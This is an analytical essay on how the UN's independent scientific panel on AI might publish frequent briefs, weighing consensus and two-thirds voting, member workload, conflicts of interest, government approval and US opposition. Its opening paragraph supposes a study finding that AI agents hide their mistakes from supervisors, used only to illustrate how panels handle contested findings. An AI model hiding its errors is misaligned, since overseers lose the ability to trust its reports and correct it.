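Authors in a hurry usually reach agreement, but on less. At the UN briefing on 1 July, according to the automatic transcript, Maria Ressa said that the Panel had written its report in about a month and a half. She called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. Suppose a new study finds that AI agents hide their mistakes from supervisors. If 30 members find it convincing and 10 want another team to repeat it, they will probably leave it out of a brief due on Friday or mention it too vaguely for anyone to act on.

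Ressa spoke only of concern, but the same process would also tone down positive findings. If 30 members thought a new safeguard worked well and ten doubted it, the brief would understate the majority's confidence in it.

Frequent updating would also give advisers more drafts to review. Under the Report's 2024 rules, the state nominees should meet at least twice while the writers prepare each report, and then see a near-final version. Eight outputs a year would therefore require at least 16 meetings and eight near-final drafts. Canada's nominee is the country's chief science adviser, who presumably has many other duties. Australia had no nominee on the list that the UK government updated in July 2025. The Chair could publish on time even if half the advisers stopped replying, but their agreement would then mean much less.

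Governments are the slowest to agree, because several ministries may have to read a sentence about, say, AI and jobs and send instructions before a diplomat can accept it. Tony Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, puts the IPCC's cycle at six to seven years and its biodiversity counterpart's at three. He adds that climate approvals have become harder as the subject has become more politicised. An assessment body could not put eight texts a year through line-by-line approval, so one that wants government approval has to reserve it for a single document.

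### The chance that somebody blocks a text

Suppose every output has a 10% chance that someone with the power to block it does so. A body that publishes one report a year then fails in one year out of ten. If it publishes eight separate texts and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one fails is

$$1 - 0.9^8 \approx 0.57$$

or 57%. To keep the yearly risk at 10%, each of the eight texts could have only a 1.3% chance of failure.

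The more frequent failures are less alarming than they look because each one is smaller. A body that publishes one annual report loses the whole year's work if the report is blocked, while a body that publishes eight briefs a year loses an eighth of its work for each one blocked. On average, both lose 10% of what they write. The body that publishes briefs would have a public failure in more than half of years but would almost never lose everything.

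It is also doubtful that the risks are independent. If the main danger is one government that rejects the whole enterprise, it will block all eight texts or none, and the risk stays at 10%. If the main danger is a dispute over a particular subject, splitting up the report helps. When each of eight subjects has a 10% chance of an unresolvable dispute, a single report that needs agreement on all of them has the same 57% chance of being blocked, whereas with eight briefs a dispute over one doesn't stop the other seven. However, diplomats negotiating a large report can trade a sentence on jobs for one on cyberattacks, and a short brief gives them nothing to trade. This favours the large report only where governments approve the text, since scientists shouldn't trade findings.

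The voting rule matters more than the number of texts. If all 40 members must agree and each independently has a 1% chance of objecting, there is a 33% chance that at least one will block a text. If two-thirds are enough, 14 members must object to block it.

| Chance that any one member objects | At least one of 40 objects | At least 14 of 40 object |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33% | Practically never |
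| 10% | 99% | About once in 50,000 texts |
| 30% | Practically always | 30% |

A two-thirds rule therefore deals well with scattered objectors but not with a large bloc. The table also assumes that members decide independently, which is less likely when they share a discipline, an employer or a government that is watching them.

### Members who can't keep up

Frequent updates favour members who have more time to review drafts. If each text goes through three rounds of comments and a member needs eight hours per round, one report a year takes her 24 hours, while eight texts take 192, or almost five working weeks. A professor with assistants can share out the reading, but a colleague at a small university who teaches every day and reads technical English slowly cannot. Oweke describes the members as geographically dispersed experts who meet mostly online.

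Frequent updating risks counting silence as agreement. If 30 members always reply within a five-day deadline and the other ten do so half the time, a brief reflects the views of 35 people on average. The missing members would mostly be the same ones each time, which would do more harm than if they changed. If most of them came from poorer countries, a brief in the name of 40 experts from 37 countries would in practice come mainly from the better-funded ones.

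Governments have already raised this problem about the meetings where they discuss the Panel's findings. According to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), Zambia abstained on a draft resolution about AI governance in November 2026 because developing countries had no secured resources to take part properly in the second Global Dialogue. When the General Assembly appointed the Panel, Iran said that the "voice of developing countries must be heard", and the UK called the ability to reflect diverse perspectives one of the "essential ingredients" of the Panel's legitimacy (Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*).

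The Panel could require explicit approval from a set number of members in each region before it publishes anything. This would slow some briefs, but it would show when a region had not taken part. Money for research assistants and translating drafts would help more, because it would let the slower members keep up.

### Agreement that hides disagreement

The sharpest criticism of the Panel is that it claims too much agreement. A week after the July report, Tucker and colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden wrote that the Panel's mandate is to document disagreements as well as consensus, but they found a "smoothed broad consensus" instead. The remark that no member endorses every point shows that the members disagreed, but not about what, how many were on each side or why. Disagreement is normal among 40 experts from many disciplines, and showing it is a large part of such a panel's purpose.

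The Panel listed subjects on which it could draw no confident conclusions, but admitting uncertainty is different from reporting disagreement. If all 40 members think the evidence on AI and productivity is too thin, a minister should wait for more. If 25 think AI agents are already dangerous and 15 don't, she has a decision to make and would want to know why the 15 disagree.

Ressa gave a different account on 1 July, saying that scientists "across every divide you can imagine" had looked at the same evidence and reached the same conclusions. Both accounts may be right, if the members agreed easily on the main points and dropped the rest for lack of time. Nobody outside the Panel can tell, because it has published no rule for what counts as consensus. Tucker and colleagues want such a rule and records of the deliberations. They also want wording that shows how strong the evidence is for each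 position.

Their other complaint is that the Panel has not shown its independence from industry or from states. The July report lists its funders, which are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund with roots in technology wealth. It doesn't give the amounts or conditions, and the Panel had published no declarations of members' individual interests. Tucker and colleagues stress that this is not evidence of capture, but they don't think the public should have to take independence on trust. One of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN body that recommended creating the Panel, so they are not opposed to the idea.

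The September press release partly answers them by ruling out both UN review and direction by the secretariat. But the UN's digital technology office, which has its own policies to promote, still coordinates the secretariat. According to Oweke, member states had been unwilling to place the secretariat there and wanted to draw on a wider group of UN agencies. The result is a compromise in which agencies such as UNESCO contribute staff.

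Frequent publication makes it more urgent to manage conflicts of interest. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at big American technology companies. Their influence is diluted in an annual report on the whole of AI. For a brief about one company's failure, the Panel has to decide within days whether a member who works for that company or a competitor should step aside, which it can do only if it already has everyone's declarations and a rule for using them. Tucker and colleagues mention several organizations as models. The European Medicines Agency has a searchable public database of its experts' declarations, the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports, and an IPCC committee reviews them in confidence. The public database suits fast work best, because journalists could check a brief's authors on the day it appears.

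### Publishing without everyone's agreement

Morse and colleagues' 2025 proposal for the Panel contains the most detailed alternative to unanimity. A working group agrees on its own report by consensus, which is easier than it sounds because the report is supposed to include every credible position. The group can release its draft immediately, but a committee of independent experts must approve the final version by a two-thirds vote. The same committee must reach consensus on the annual report, which also includes all credible positions. A council of 40 governments then tries to approve the annual report by consensus, but can approve it by a two-thirds vote.

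A government that dislikes a passage can add a footnote of dissent on its own or try to change the wording, which requires the support of two-thirds of the council. Morse and colleagues compare the footnotes to the reservations that states attach to treaties. Advisory councils for industry and civil society could add footnotes too, but only if all their members agreed.

Letting governments amend findings by a two-thirds vote would stop any single government from holding up the report. The proposal chooses this rule over the IPCC's consensus because a one-year cycle leaves little time for negotiation, and it notes that the UN General Assembly also decides its most important questions by two-thirds. But 27 governments could then rewrite a finding that the experts still believe, and their vote can't show that the experts were wrong. Printing the experts' original sentence beside every amended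 one would let readers judge for themselves.

Publishing minority views is the quickest remedy, because writers can describe in an afternoon a disagreement that might take a month to resolve. The idea also has support from people who want very different things from the UN. Tucker and colleagues defend existing regulation such as the EU's AI Act. *How the UN Can Play a Constructive but Limited Role*, from the National Taxpayers Union, an American advocacy group, argues for regulatory restraint, but it too recommends that the Panel publish divergent views where scientists are still debating, rather than the majority's view. Someone must decide which views are credible, though. A simple test would be to require at least three members to sign a view and cite evidence for it, so that one stubborn member, or one with an employer to protect, can't fill every brief with objections.

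The Panel already labels some of its work as provisional, calling its July report "preliminary" and its September brief an "advance unedited version". But it has no later step at which members confirm, amend or withdraw each finding. The UN's committee on atomic radiation is a partial model. The General Assembly acknowledges the committee's reports afterwards in resolutions, and Pouget and colleagues think this reinforces the reports' legitimacy. The Panel could confirm its briefs in the next annual report and leave any acknowledgement by governments until then.

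Delegation reduces the number of people who have to agree. The whole Panel would decide once a year which subjects a small group may cover, what evidence it needs and how long a brief may be. The group could then publish within those limits under its own members' names. If each member has a 1% chance of holding out, a group of six has about a 6% chance of deadlock, compared with 33% for all 40. The Panel wouldn't need anyone's permission to do this. Oweke explains that the resolution that created the Panel set no process for making its rules, so the co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to create one.

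| Remedy | How it saves time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds votes | A few objectors can't hold up a text | A large bloc can still block it, and may be able to rewrite it |
| Footnotes and minority views | Writers describe a dispute instead of settling it | Someone has to judge which views are credible |
| Provisional status, later endorsement | Full agreement can come after publication | Others quote the text as final |
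| Delegated authority | Fewer people have to agree | A few members speak with the Panel's name |

Delegation saves the most time but carries the greatest risk. Tucker and colleagues already think the July report's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk mirrors the research agendas of some of the Panel's most prominent members, and a bureau of five that chose the subjects and wrote the briefs would invite the same complaint more often. The remedies work better together. A small group could quickly publish a brief under its own names, with any dissent signed by three members, and all 40 members would have to confirm or withdraw it in the next annual report.

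### How much government approval adds

Pouget and colleagues argue that the IPCC's slow approvals make its reports more influential, because governments that have accepted the text can build its findings directly into national and international policy. A government will also find it awkward to dispute a sentence in a negotiation after approving it. Oweke is concerned about political influence, but he warns that complete isolation from governments can make scientists' findings irrelevant to policy. He thinks the climate and biodiversity bodies show that the right balance can help bring about collective action.

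It is hard to say how much of this comes from approval, because there is no IPCC without it for comparison. Some reports have done well without approval. The UK government alone commissioned the 2006 Stern Review on the economics of climate change, yet Pouget and colleagues credit the review with influencing the UN's work without any formal coordination. Approval also doesn't guarantee action. At the July briefing, a reporter from the news agency AFP said that the IPCC had mostly described the science 30 years ago and that "it didn't work".

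The opposing view is that approval damages the science itself. Bengio told the same briefing that evidence and preferences are different kinds of things, and that "when they mix, the truth gets distorted". His example was the political wrangling over the IPCC's summary, and he said that people who had witnessed it advised the Panel to separate science from policy. Pouget and colleagues report that critics have accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of compromise. Tucker and colleagues call the summary the IPCC's sharpest independence problem. Experts keep control of the long report underneath, which limits the damage, but ministers mostly read the summary.

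Fast briefs on AI address uncertain questions, the kind that Pouget and colleagues think politicians can most easily distort. A brief would also probably be out of date by the time every government had approved it. Approval makes more sense for findings that will still hold in three years, such as which countries lack the means to test AI models. A body could publish briefs quickly without government approval and ask governments every few years to approve a short text of settled findings.

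Pouget and colleagues also warned in 2024 against a UN process run by scientists alone. They feared that it would dilute the content on AI risks and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving every government. The Panel is close to such a process. Its report does not seem to have diluted the content on risks, since Tucker and colleagues complain that it gives catastrophic risk too much prominence. It is too early to judge whether the Panel will lack legitimacy. According to Oweke, developing countries wanted a tenuous link through which governments could give the Panel administrative guidance, and richer countries fiercely opposed this in the talks that set it up. Developing countries, which most wanted a say, are therefore the most likely to feel that a stream of briefs has nothing to do with them.

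Government consensus on AI would be hard to reach even without frequent updates. On 25 November 2026, a General Assembly committee voted 79 to 57 to approve a Russian draft resolution that would affirm the UN's role in discussing non-military AI and also addressed support for the Panel and the Global Dialogue. EconoTimes reported 47 abstentions, while a Russian news report, CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), gives 42. The UK said the vote showed that there was no consensus on the text. Russia's deputy representative blamed Western resistance to sharing technology, whereas Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural.

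The 79 votes were 58% of those cast for or against. The vote wasn't about a scientific finding, but if governments divided the same way over a report, the report would fail under Morse and colleagues' two-thirds rule.

### The American refusals

The United States has not supported either assessment. It gave feedback on drafts of the Report's 2026 edition but declined to back the final version, as Bengio confirmed when the Report came out on 3 February. Nine days later, the United States voted against appointing the Panel's members. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay also against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the UN (2026) meeting record. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

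The United States objected to the Panel's existence as well as to the way the UN had chosen its members. AP (2026) reported that the American delegate called the Panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and said that the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence.

A faster format would have answered none of these objections. The Panel had not yet published anything, so its schedule can't have been the problem. Frequent briefs might have increased American opposition, since the leading AI companies are mostly American and the first brief was about one of them. A clearer selection process might have removed one objection, but the one about the UN's mandate would have remained. In September, the American representative at the Security Council again rejected global governance of AI, according to CNews.

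The refusal to back the Report is harder to interpret, because the government hasn't explained it. If American officials disliked particular passages, a modular report might have helped, because they could have endorsed the chapter on cyberattacks, for example, without having to accept or reject the whole document. Their comments on the drafts suggest they took the content seriously. But the United States also left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026, and a government withdrawing from international commitments probably wouldn't endorse a single chapter either.

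Such a government may object to the act of signing. A standing evidence base or a rolling text has no launch where states are expected to declare support, so American officials could use the findings without endorsing them. Two American scientists, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, sit on the Panel despite their government's vote, because members serve in a personal capacity. The Report also came out on schedule without American backing, since its rules give no government a veto. Under the IPCC's consensus rule, one determined government could have held up the summary.
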